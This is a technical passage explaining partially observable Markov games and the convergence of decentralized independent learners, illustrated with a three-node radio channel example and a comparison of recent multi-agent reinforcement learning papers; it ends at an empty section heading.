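# Markov games with local observations and local rewards: formal structure and when decentralized learning converges

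## Markov games, partial observation and independent learners

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a model of several agents who act at the same time in a shared environment. Their joint actions determine each agent's reward and how the environment is likely to change. In a partially observable Markov game, each agent sees only a private and often noisy signal of the environment. The model fits radio networks, energy systems and teams of robots, where each device has its own sensors but the outcome depends on all the devices' actions. Many researchers study whether agents in such a game settle into stable behaviour when each learns separately from its own experience, and what behaviour they settle into.

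*Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, by Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, uses two radio nodes sharing one channel as a test case. Each node has a buffer that holds one message, and at every time step it decides whether to send. If exactly one node sends, the message gets through and both nodes earn 1. If both send, the messages collide and stay in their buffers. After a successful send, the first node's buffer refills with probability 0.9 and the second's with probability 0.1. Neither node observes the other's buffer, and at the end of each step it receives only a noisy signal of whether a message got through. Starting from two full buffers, the best pair of four-step plans earns 3.89 out of a possible 4.

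That is a complete partially observable Markov game. The easiest way to see what each part does is to remove the parts and then add them back.

### From one decision-maker to many

A Markov game with a single node that sees everything is a Markov decision process. It has states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. Because of the Markov property, the node loses nothing by ignoring earlier states and actions.

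Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, added a second player. The transition now depends on the joint action $a=(a_1,a_2)$, and each player has its own reward $r_i(s,a)$. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general dynamic model of a game and note that Shapley proved it has a stationary equilibrium, in which players' choices depend only on the current state. Shapley assumed that play eventually ends with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* dropped that assumption, and Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, showed that two-player games with finitely many states and actions have a value even when play never ends and players do not discount future rewards.

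The other extension keeps one agent but hides the state. The agent receives an observation $o$ whose probability depends on the state. This model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) credits to Åström's work of 1965. Memory now helps the agent choose actions, but the agent can compress everything it has seen into a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It can then treat the belief as the state of an ordinary, though much larger, decision process.

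Combining both extensions gives the partially observable Markov game, also called the partially observable stochastic game. A close relative, the game tree with imperfect information, goes back to Kuhn in 1953. According to the textbook chapter *State Uncertainty*, Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein introduced the model to artificial intelligence in 2004 in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, the conference version of the paper with the radio nodes. The model consists of the agents, the states and their initial distribution, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, the joint probabilities $P(s', o \mid s, a)$ of the next state and everyone's observations, and a reward function $R_i$ for each agent. With one agent, it reduces to Åström's model. If every agent observes the full state, it is Shapley's model extended to any number of players. If all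 agents share one reward, it is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

The belief trick does not survive the combination. Node 1's best guess about node 2's buffer depends on what node 2 has been doing, which depends on signals that node 1 never saw. There is no common belief to work with, and Bernstein and colleagues had to widen each agent's belief to cover the other agents' future plans as well as the state. In general, then, an agent's policy runs on its whole local history of observations and actions, $h_i=(o_{i,1},a_{i,1},\dots,o_{i,t})$. When the agents randomize independently, the joint policy is a product policy,

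$$\pi(a \mid h)=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

A node with two actions and two possible signals has 15 observation histories over four steps, by a formula in Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each node therefore has 32,768 deterministic plans, and two such nodes have over a billion possible pairs of plans.

### What an agent tries to maximize

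The value $V_i(\pi)$ is what agent $i$ can expect to earn when everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$. There are three common ways of adding it up. If play lasts a fixed number $H$ of steps, the value is simply the expected total:

$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, use this finite-horizon objective. If play goes on forever the total may be infinite, and the usual repair is a discount factor $\gamma<1$ that makes a reward count for less the later it comes:

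$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The same formula gives the expected total in a game that continues after each step with probability $\gamma$, which is close to Shapley's original setting. The average-reward objective is what the agent earns per step in the long run:

$$V_i(\pi)=\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

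Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, uses the long-run average reward. The choice of criterion matters when comparing theorems, because a thousand bad steps at the start do not affect the long-run average but determine nearly all of a heavily discounted return.

### Equilibrium, gap and regret

With one agent, a solution is a policy with the highest value. With several agents there is usually no single number to maximize, and the standard definitions look instead at who would want to change. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if

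$$V_i(\pi)\ \ge\ V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i',$$

so that no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The Nash gap measures how far a joint policy falls short:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\pi_i'}\big[V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\big].$$

This is the most that any one agent could gain by switching alone, and a joint policy with a gap of at most $\epsilon$ is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Some papers add up the agents' gains instead of taking the largest, as *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) does for two players. The choice makes little difference, since the sum goes to zero exactly when the maximum does.

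Regret belongs to a whole run of learning. Suppose the agents use the joint policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$ one after another. Agent $i$'s average regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)=\max_{\pi_i'}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V_i(\pi_i',\pi^t_{-i})-V_i(\pi^t)\big],$$

or how much more it would have earned per round with the best single fixed policy, had the others behaved exactly as they did. (Other learners would of course have reacted, so this is a yardstick and not a forecast.) A coarse correlated equilibrium, or CCE, is a distribution $\mu$ over joint policies with

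$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}[V_i(\pi)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}[V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})]\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } \pi_i',$$

which means that nobody gains by opting out in advance in favour of a fixed policy. The last two formulas are nearly the same. Let $\mu$ pick one of the $T$ rounds at random, and "every agent's regret is at most $\epsilon$" becomes "$\mu$ is a CCE up to $\epsilon$".

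The radio channel shows how much Nash equilibria and CCEs can differ. Suppose both nodes always have a message waiting, and the rewards are changed so that a node earns 1 only when its own message gets through. If node 1 waits with any positive probability, node 2's best reply is to always send, because only sending can earn a reward. So in every Nash equilibrium of a single round, at least one node always sends and the other earns nothing. Both nodes always sending is also an equilibrium, so the Nash gap is zero even though every message is lost. If a public coin decides who sends instead, each node earns ½ on average, and neither can do better by committing to a fixed rule. This is a CCE, and two nodes that randomize independently cannot reproduce it.

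A CCE can also put all its weight on strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites a proof of this by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk.

### What an independent learner may see

An independent learner updates its policy from its own observations, actions and rewards. It has no access to the other agents' observations, actions, rewards or policies, and it is not given a model of the game. In Ozdaglar and colleagues' "minimal information" setting, it may not even know that there is another player.

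Papers differ a lot in how much an independent learner can observe. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, let both players see the full state and hide only the opponent's action. Etesami's players see their own local state and must learn even their own transition probabilities. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (2023) gives a radio version, in which senders set their transmission power from their own queue and payoff. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's setting, players see only a noisy signal of their local state.

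Methods for independent learners can still rely on some coordination. The method of Daskalakis and colleagues needs one player to learn much more slowly than the other, so the two must agree beforehand on who is the slow one. They acknowledge this and reserve the term "strong independence" for learners without agreed roles. They also limit how much each player may store, to rule out schemes in which the players use their sequences of actions to reconstruct the whole game and then solve it privately. Etesami identifies another form of coordination in an earlier method by Qin and Etesami, which needed a signal to end each episode so that all players updated together.

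Independent learning differs from decentralized execution, which only requires each agent to act on its own information after training. A central program may have trained all the agents in a simulator where it saw every observation and the hidden state. Amato calls this centralized training for decentralized execution and reports that it is the most common arrangement in cooperative problems. Decentralized training is a much stronger requirement, because every agent must learn from local data from the first step. It is the only option when agents must learn while deployed.

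Some methods let neighbours exchange messages while they train. *State Uncertainty* treats a message as one more action, which the other agents observe through their usual signals, so messages require no new formalism. They do affect convergence proofs, because an agent that receives its neighbours' rewards is no longer an independent learner. A theorem about agents that receive these rewards does not cover nodes that observe only the channel.

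### What "converges" can mean

A complete claim that learners converge specifies both what settles (the mode) and what it settles on (the target). *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines three modes for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The table restates these definitions using the Nash gap and adds two more modes.

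| Mode | What goes to zero as $T$ grows | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | $\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^T)$ | The policies now in use approach equilibrium |
| Random iterate | $\frac1T\sum_{t\le T}\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^t)$ | A round picked at random is probably close |
| Best iterate | $\min_{t\le T}\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^t)$ | At least one round so far was close |
| Time average | $\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi^T)$, with $\bar\pi^T$ the average policy | The average of past policies approaches equilibrium |
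| Vanishing regret | $\max_i \mathrm{Reg}_i(T)$, or its positive part | No fixed policy would have done noticeably better |

Last-iterate convergence implies random-iterate convergence, which implies best-iterate convergence, but the rates can differ greatly. Cai and colleagues studied optimistic multiplicative weights, a standard rule that shifts probability towards actions that have done well and counts the latest round twice. In zero-sum games with two actions each and an equilibrium that mixes both, the best iterate's gap shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$, up to a constant that is the same for every such game. No guarantee on the average gap that covers all these games can be faster than $1/\log T$. The last iterate has no common rate, although the policies eventually converge to equilibrium in each game. Independent learners can do little with a best-iterate guarantee because they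 can't compute the gap and so can't identify the round where it was smallest.

Matching pennies is the classic case of average play converging while actual play circles. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Let $x$ and $y$ be their current probabilities of heads, and let both learn by multiplicative weights in continuous time:

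$$\dot x = 2x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \dot y=-2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

Player 1 moves towards heads while player 2 favours heads, and player 2 moves away from whatever player 1 favours. The product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant along any such path, because the terms in the derivative of its logarithm cancel. The product is largest at the equilibrium, so players who start from any other mixed pair never reach the equilibrium and instead go round a closed loop. From $x=0.8$, $y=0.5$, player 1's probability of heads swings between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, and at least one player could always gain more than 0.4 by switching.

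Both $x$ and $y$ still average exactly ½ over each loop. Dividing the first equation by $x(1-x)$ turns its left side into the rate of change of $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$. This logarithm returns to its starting value after each loop, so $2y-1$ averages zero and $y$ averages ½. The same argument works for $x$. A similar calculation gives an average payoff of zero, and both players' regret vanishes.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that for a broad family of regularized learning rules in continuous time, in any zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result also holds for networks of players who each play zero-sum games against their neighbours. Regret falls like $1/t$ in all these cases, so a regret curve does not show whether the system settles or cycles.

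Older theorems often use "convergence" in the averaged sense. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Ozdaglar and colleagues say that it converges when those estimated frequencies converge. Averages are harder to use in games with states, because changing the policy changes which states come up and the value is no longer linear in the policy. Daskalakis and colleagues warn that averaging the iterates may fail altogether in such games.

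Gradient methods aim at a stationary point, where no agent can raise its own value to first order by a small change in its policy, though a large change might still raise it. A Nash equilibrium rules out gains from large changes too, but only within the class of policies that the definition allows. Etesami compares stationary policies with one another, whereas Jordan and Kamgarpour let a deviating agent use its full local history. A joint policy can therefore be an equilibrium under the first definition but not the second, if an agent with more memory has a better reply. A CCE is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, and vanishing regret is enough to reach it. None of these conditions guarantees the joint optimum, the policy with the highest total value, since the two nodes that jam each other are also in equilibrium.

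One algorithm can have several of these guarantees. For arbitrary rewards, Etesami proves that the algorithm's average regret falls like $T^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, which yields an approximate CCE. The proof that the policies themselves converge to an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in the last iterate and without a stated rate, requires a further condition called variational stability. Roughly, this means that the agents' combined payoff gradients always point towards the equilibrium.

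## Writing the game down on a graph

Theorems about independent learners almost always assume something about which agents affect which others. A theorem may require that the agents' states evolve separately, or that an agent's reward depends only on its neighbours. Whether a real system meets such a condition depends partly on how it is modelled, and even a small detail, such as what happens to a lost packet, can determine whether the condition holds.

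### The parts of the game

Written out in full, a partially observable Markov game is a tuple

$$\mathcal G=\big(N,\{S_i\},\{A_i\},\{\Omega_i\},P,\{O_i\},\{r_i\},\mu,\ \gamma\text{ or }H\big).$$

The set of agents is $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$. Agent $i$ has a local state $s_i\in S_i$, chooses actions $a_i\in A_i$ and receives signals $o_i\in\Omega_i$. The joint state is $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$, and $\mu$ is the initial distribution over joint states. Anything that belongs to no agent, such as the weather, can be represented as the state of a dummy agent with no choices. The last entry is a discount factor $\gamma$ or a horizon $H$.

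At each step, the game is in a joint state $s$, and each agent $i$ receives a signal $o_i$ with probability $O_i(o_i\mid s)$, where $O_i$ is its observation kernel. Each agent then picks an action using only its own information. Agent $i$ earns $r_i(s,a)$, where $a$ is the joint action, and the game moves to joint state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, where $P$ is the transition kernel.

Here is a small instance, the channel example. Three agents sit in a line, 1–2–3, and share a radio channel. Each has a buffer that is either empty ($s_i=0$) or holds one packet ($s_i=1$), and each either waits ($a_i=0$) or transmits ($a_i=1$). Transmitting with an empty buffer sends nothing, so the useful quantity is $x_i=s_ia_i$, which is 1 exactly when agent $i$ puts a packet on the air. A waiting packet stays where it is. In every other case the next buffer is full with probability 0.4. The sensor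 reads the buffer correctly with probability 0.9. For one agent, the kernels are

$$P_i^{\text{wait}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_i^{\text{transmit}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad O_i=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Rows give the buffer's current state (empty, then full). Columns give its next state in the first two matrices and the sensor reading in the third. Each buffer starts full with probability ½, independently of the others.

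The reward is

$$r_i=x_i\Big(1-1.2\sum_{j\sim i}x_j\Big),$$

where $j\sim i$ means that $j$ is next to $i$ in the line. A packet that goes out alone earns 1, and a collision with one neighbour costs the sender 0.2. Agent 2 can also collide with both neighbours at once, which costs it 1.4. An agent that sends nothing earns 0. The best single round for the group has both ends sending while the middle waits, for a total of 2, and the worst has all three sending, for a total of −1.8.

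### Who influences, who observes, who pays

The joint kernel for three buffers has 64 rows, one for each combination of joint state and joint action. With ten agents it would have more than a million. The rules above require only four rows per agent because each buffer depends on only a few variables.

Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, record this kind of structure with three directed graphs on the same set of agents:

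- In the state graph, an edge from $j$ to $i$ means that agent $j$'s state or action affects agent $i$'s next state.
- In the observation graph, it means that agent $i$ observes agent $j$.
- In the reward graph, it means that agent $j$'s state or action enters agent $i$'s reward.

Let $I_S(i)$, $I_O(i)$ and $I_R(i)$ be the sets of agents with an edge into $i$ in the state, observation and reward graphs, each together with $i$ itself. The three parts of the game then break up as

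$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i}P_i\big(s_i'\mid s_{I_S(i)},a_{I_S(i)}\big),$$

$$O_i(o_i\mid s)=O_i\big(o_i\mid s_{I_O(i)}\big),\qquad r_i(s,a)=r_i\big(s_{I_R(i)},a_{I_R(i)}\big).$$

The product in the first line requires the agents' next states to be independent given the current states and actions. Syed and Bai let each agent see the exact states of the agents it observes and do not consider noisy sensors. Replacing these exact observations with a noisy kernel does not change the graphs.

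The three graphs can differ. In Syed and Bai's example of temperature control in a building, heat passes through the walls, so the state graph joins every pair of zones that share a wall. Each agent measures only its own zone's temperature and is rewarded only for keeping that temperature steady, so the observation and reward graphs have no edges between zones. In the channel example, the state and observation graphs link each agent only to itself, and the line 1–2–3 appears only in the reward graph. A single graph of "who interacts with whom" would join neighbours in both systems and would not show this difference.

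Some models use a single graph. In *Distributed Online Planning for Min-Max Problems in Networked Markov Games*, Tzikas, Park and colleagues (2024) use one undirected graph for communication, rewards and transitions. They assume that the next states of an agent and its neighbours depend only on the current states and actions of that same group. This rules out some influence even between neighbours. In the line, agent 1's group is {1, 2}, so agent 3 cannot affect agent 2's next state, although agents 2 and 3 are neighbours. Tzikas and colleagues note that the assumption fits robots that move independently.

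Syed and Bai also trace the edges backwards through time to find every agent whose state or action can affect agent $i$'s value under given policies. For agent 1 in the channel example, these are agents 1 and 2. Agent 3 doesn't affect agent 1's value while the policies stay fixed. While the agents are learning, though, agent 3 affects agent 1 by a route that none of the three graphs shows: agent 3's transmissions change what agent 2 earns, which changes what agent 2 learns to do, which changes what agent 1 earns.

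### When a collided packet stays in the buffer

In the game as defined so far, a collision destroys the packet. Suppose instead that a collided packet stays in the buffer for another try. The chance that agent $i$'s next buffer is full becomes

$$P_i(1\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s_i=1\text{ and either } a_i=0\text{ or } x_j=1\text{ for some neighbour } j,\\[2pt]0.4&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

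The sensors and rewards are the same as before. If agent 1 transmits a packet, its next buffer is now full with probability 0.4 when agent 2 is silent and with probability 1 when agent 2 also sends. The state graph now includes the line 1–2–3, and the agents' dynamics are coupled. By keeping agent 2's buffer full, agent 3 can affect agent 1's value even under fixed policies.

Either version can be right, depending on what the nodes send. A node that streams temperature readings may as well drop a collided packet, since a fresher reading will follow, but a node that transfers a file must resend the packet. The two-node channel of Bernstein and colleagues keeps collided messages, so it is coupled.

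Jordan and Kamgarpour tested their algorithm on a two-user channel with decoupled dynamics. A user who transmits clears its packet with probability 0.8 whatever the other user does, and the only effect of interference is to reduce both users' rewards by 0.35. They present wireless networks as a natural case of decoupled dynamics, but they also describe queues as changing according to whether transmissions succeed, and interference as making success less likely. Those descriptions fit a decoupled system only if packets lost to interference leave the queue anyway, so any protocol that retransmits after a collision breaks the assumption.

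### The transition operator

It helps to treat the kernel as something that acts on whole functions at once. Fix a joint action $a$. The transition operator $P_a$ takes a function $f$ of the next state and returns its expected value given the present state:

$$(P_af)(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s').$$

If $V$ is the value of tomorrow's state, then $r_i(s,a)+\gamma(P_aV)(s)$ is the value of playing $a$ today. The operator $P_a$ takes a function of tomorrow's state and returns its expected value given today's state. For a single buffer, let $f$ be 1 if the buffer is full and 0 if it is empty, so that $P_af$ is the probability that the buffer is full tomorrow. If the player waits, this probability is 0.4 when the buffer is empty today and 1 when it is full, and if the player transmits, it is 0.4 in both cases.

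The adjoint operator $P_a^*$ carries probabilities forwards:

$$(P_a^*b)(s')=\sum_s b(s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

A buffer that is full with probability ½ is full with probability 0.7 after waiting and 0.4 after transmitting. The two operators always agree on expectations,

$$\sum_{s'}(P_a^*b)(s')\,f(s')=\sum_s b(s)\,(P_af)(s),$$

so one can push the distribution forwards or pull the function back, whichever is easier. Pulling back gives ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 1 = 0.7 again. With finitely many states both operators are the same matrix: $P_a$ multiplies a column of values from the left, and $P_a^*$ multiplies a row of probabilities from the right.

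Now let every agent follow a fixed memoryless policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)$, which looks only at the latest signal. Averaging over signals gives the chance of each action in each state, $\bar\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\sum_{o_i}O_i(o_i\mid s)\,\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)$. The closed-loop operator averages over actions as well:

$$(T^\pi f)(s)=\sum_a\Big(\prod_i\bar\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\Big)(P_af)(s).$$

Once every agent's policy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary Markov chain. Suppose all three agents transmit whenever their sensors read full. An empty buffer is then full at the next step with probability 0.4, and a full one stays full or refills with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. In the long run, each buffer is full about 43% of the time. Agents 1 and 3 each earn about 0.21 per step, while agent 2 earns about 0.03 because it can collide with two neighbours.

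If collided packets stay in the buffer, the same policies give a different chain. When agent 1's buffer is full, the probability that it is also full at the next step is 0.46 if agent 2's buffer is empty and 0.95 if agent 2's buffer is full.

Policies can also add influence that the environment's graph lacks. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, separate the direct effect of one agent's state on another's next state from the indirect effect that passes through an agent's action. If agent 2 could see agent 3's buffer and adjusted its transmissions to it, then with retransmission, agent 3's buffer would affect agent 1's next buffer within a single step, although no edge joins them. Policies can weaken influence too. In a two-agent example from the paper, agent 2's next state copies agent 1's action, the strongest possible coupling.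 But if agent 1's action probabilities barely react to its own state, that state has almost no effect on agent 2.

One more operator turns a signal and an action into an updated belief. Take one agent in the decoupled version, with belief $b$ about its own buffer. It sees signal $o$ and then plays $a$. Let $D_o$ multiply each $b(s)$ by $O_i(o\mid s)$, the chance of that signal in that state. The belief about the next buffer is

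$$b'=\frac{P_a^*D_o\,b}{\sum_s O_i(o\mid s)\,b(s)}.$$

The agent first reweights its belief by the evidence and then predicts the next state. The denominator is the probability of seeing $o$. If the agent's belief that the buffer is full starts at ½, a reading of "full" raises it to 0.9. If the agent then waits, the belief rises to 0.94. If it transmits instead, the belief becomes 0.4 whatever it was before, because both rows of the transmit matrix are the same.

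The formula also works for the joint state if an observer sees every agent's signals and actions. Jordan and Kamgarpour use the fact that when the agents' dynamics and sensors are independent, this observer's belief is the product of the agents' separate beliefs. With retransmission, the belief is no longer a product, and agent 1 can't apply the formula even to its own buffer, because it would need to know whether agent 2 had transmitted.

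### What is Markov and what is not

Under memoryless local policies, the joint state is a Markov chain with operator $T^\pi$. If the agents have finite memories instead, the joint state together with all their memories is a Markov chain. A single agent's stream of signals is usually not a Markov chain.

Suppose an agent in the channel example waits for two steps, and its sensor reads "empty" at the second. If the first reading was "full", the third will be "full" with probability 0.72. If the first was "empty", the probability is only 0.46. The latest signal and the actions are the same in both cases, but the first reading still helps predict the buffer. If the agent had transmitted after first reading "full", the probability would be 0.45 instead of 0.72, because after a transmission the first reading no longer helps predict the buffer. A learner that treats its latest signal as the state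 groups these cases together, in proportions that change with its own policy.

The kind of problem an agent faces also depends on the other agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the standard result that an agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process if the state is visible and all the others follow fixed stationary policies. If the others have internal memories that the agent can't see, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process. With noisy signals, the problem is partially observable even when the others have no memory. These results hold only while the others' policies stay fixed, and Garrido-Merchán notes that every run of simultaneous learning violates that condition.

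Agent 2's learning affects agent 1's problem less when packets are lost than when they are retransmitted. With lost packets, agent 1's buffer follows the same two transition matrices whatever agent 2 learns. Only the payoff of sending a packet changes. It is $1-1.2q$ if agent 2 sends with probability $q$, which is positive as long as $q$ is below 5/6. So agent 1 faces a problem with two hidden states and a changing reward, provided that its policy ignores the rewards it receives. With retransmission, agent 2's learning also changes how agent 1's buffer evolves, and the hidden state covers all three buffers, so it has eight possible values.

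### Modelling choices that change the game

Giving each agent its own observation kernel assumes that sensor errors are independent given the state. Garrido-Merchán keeps a joint kernel $O(o\mid s',a)$ that need not factorize, because correlated noise is common. In the two-caregiver example of *State Uncertainty*, both caregivers hear the same crying, so they receive the same signal even when it is misleading.

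In the channel, suppose a burst of interference flips all three sensors together with probability 0.1. Each sensor is still right 90% of the time, and no agent could notice the change from its own readings. But when all three buffers are full and everyone transmits on a reading of "full", any two neighbours collide with probability 0.9 instead of 0.81. The expected total reward in that state falls from −1.19 to −1.62. Shared noise can also help agents, since it lets them correlate their actions without communicating, as a public coin would.

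Then there is the question of whether an agent's policy may use its rewards. In the channel example a reward gives away a great deal:

- An agent that transmits and earns 0 learns that its buffer was empty.
- If it earns 1, it had a packet and no neighbour sent one.
- An end agent that earns −0.2 learns that agent 2 sent a packet.
- Agent 2 can tell how many neighbours it collided with, but if there was only one, it can't tell which.
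- An agent that waits earns 0 whatever happens and learns nothing.

If packets are lost, the agent learns about its own buffer too late to use the information, because after a transmission the next buffer is full with probability 0.4 regardless. If packets are retransmitted, a negative reward is proof that the packet is still there, which is better information than any sensor reading.

If policies may use rewards, it is cleanest to include the last reward in the next signal. The signal then depends on the previous states and actions of everyone in $I_R(i)$, so the edges of the reward graph reappear in the observation graph. As a result, a theorem may no longer apply to the game. For example, Jordan and Kamgarpour require each player's signal to depend only on its own local state. Their learners record rewards and use them to update their policies between episodes, but the policies themselves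 depend only on signals and actions, and so do the deviations that define their equilibrium. An agent that also used its rewards while acting might therefore gain by deviating from that equilibrium.

Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) address the same leak in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*. Their agents earn part of their reward for guessing a hidden truth, so a reward in mid-episode would reveal that truth. The agents therefore update only after each episode ends.

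Graphs may also change over time. If they follow a fixed timetable, adding the time to the state is enough. If they change at random, the current graph can become part of the state, as it does in Seier and colleagues' game. If the graph is drawn independently at every step, the randomness can sometimes be averaged out instead. Suppose agents 1 and 2 interfere only half the time. Agent 1's expected reward is then $x_1(1-0.6x_2)$, the same as under a permanent link with half the penalty. Averaging fails with retransmission because one draw decides whether both packets survive. The two next buffers are then correlated even given the states and actions, so the product formula for $P$ no longer holds.

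### Special cases

Most of the familiar models are this game with something switched off.

| Model | What it switches off | The channel example fits if |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observed Markov game | Private signals | Every agent sees all three buffers |
| Dec-POMDP | Separate rewards | Every agent earns $r_1+r_2+r_3$ |
| Dec-MDP | Separate rewards, and any uncertainty left after pooling all signals | Every agent earns the total and the sensors are perfect |
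| POMDP | Other decision-makers | Two of the agents follow fixed rules |
| Decoupled dynamics | Edges between agents in the state graph | Collisions destroy packets |
| Networked Markov game | Direct effects between agents who are not neighbours | It already does, in both versions |

Even with perfect sensors, each agent would know only its own buffer and not the others', so the channel would still not be a fully observed Markov game. Garrido-Merchán also shows that fully observed Markov games and Dec-POMDPs are incomparable, meaning neither class contains the other. They overlap only where all agents observe the state and share one reward.

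Agents who share a reward have no conflict of interest, but they still have private information, which can be enough to lower the best score they can achieve. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers face two doors, one of which hides a victim. Each rescuer gets a private hint that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both pick the right door and −10 if both pick the wrong one. If splitting up scores −2, the best plan is for each to follow their own hint, for an expected score of 5.36. If splitting up scores −20, the best plan is to ignore the hints and always enter the same door, for an expected score of 0. A planner who saw both hints would expect to score 6 in either case.

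"Networked Markov game" is the loosest name in the table. In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an agent's next state depends on its neighbours' states and its own action, while its reward and policy depend only on its own state and action. The network therefore appears only in the state graph, as in the heated building. The retransmission channel does not fit this definition because a neighbour's action also matters there. *General Sum Stochastic Games with Networked Information Flows* (Li, Ratliff and Kumar, 2022), motivated by supply chains, allows both transitions and rewards to depend on neighbours' states and actions. It specifies separately what the players see: only their own states and actions, everyone's states but only their own actions, or everything.

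### How recent papers write the tuple

Papers from the last two years define the game in broadly the same way but differ on details that matter for convergence. The table compares five of these papers, including *MATES* (2026), which trains agents without giving any of them access to the global state or the joint action.

| Paper | Agent $i$'s next state depends on | Agent $i$'s signal | Agent $i$'s reward depends on | What agents maximize |
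|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Own state and action | Noisy reading of own state | All states and actions | Own return |
| Syed and Bai | States and actions of state-graph neighbours | Exact states of observed agents | States and actions of reward-graph neighbours | Sum of returns |
| Zhang and colleagues | Neighbours' states, own action | Exact own state | Own state and action | Sum of average rewards |
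| Seier and colleagues | Shared state and joint action | Depends on next state and joint action | Next state and own action | Own return |
| *MATES* | Shared state and joint action | Depends on shared state | Present and next state, joint action | Sum of returns |

As the last column shows, three of these papers give every agent a local reward but maximize the total. For questions of equilibrium these are team problems, so a convergence result for one of them does not carry over to agents who each maximize their own $r_i$. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) makes the choice of objective explicit with a weight $\alpha$. Players maximize only their own reward at $\alpha=0$, and connected players maximize a shared one at $\alpha=1$.

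The signals also differ in timing. Jordan and Kamgarpour's signal depends only on the present state, whereas Seier and colleagues' signal depends on the new state and the actions that led to it. This difference is mostly notational, since one can store the last joint action in the state, but doing so can hide edges of the graph. In Seier and colleagues' game, the reward graph includes the social network, because agents earn part of their reward by agreeing with their neighbours. This dependence is easy to miss because the reward is formally a function of the next state and the agent's own action, and the neighbours' actions enter only through the state, which contains everyone's last actions.

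Other papers use the graph for something else. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) uses it to define an extra reward term that depends on the actions of the neighbours an agent cares about, while the ordinary reward may depend on every agent. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) adds a changing graph of who can send messages to whom and does not restrict transitions or rewards. A sparse graph in a paper's definition is therefore no evidence that the dynamics are sparse.

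The definition in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) lists a set of observations for each agent but no observation kernel, so it does not specify whether the sensors are noisy or whether their errors are correlated. The paper calls its training decentralized, but the value estimates that guide each agent's updates take the joint observation as input. The agents are therefore not independent learners, even though each one acts only on its own observation.

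## Choosing what each agent remembers

A single agent's observations do not usually form a Markov chain, so an agent that remembers part of its past can often do better than one that uses only its latest observation. It can't remember everything for long, because with two observations and two actions the number of possible histories quadruples at every step. The choice of what the agent remembers determines which policies it can learn and which deviations are considered when deciding whether the result is an equilibrium.

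### Four policy classes

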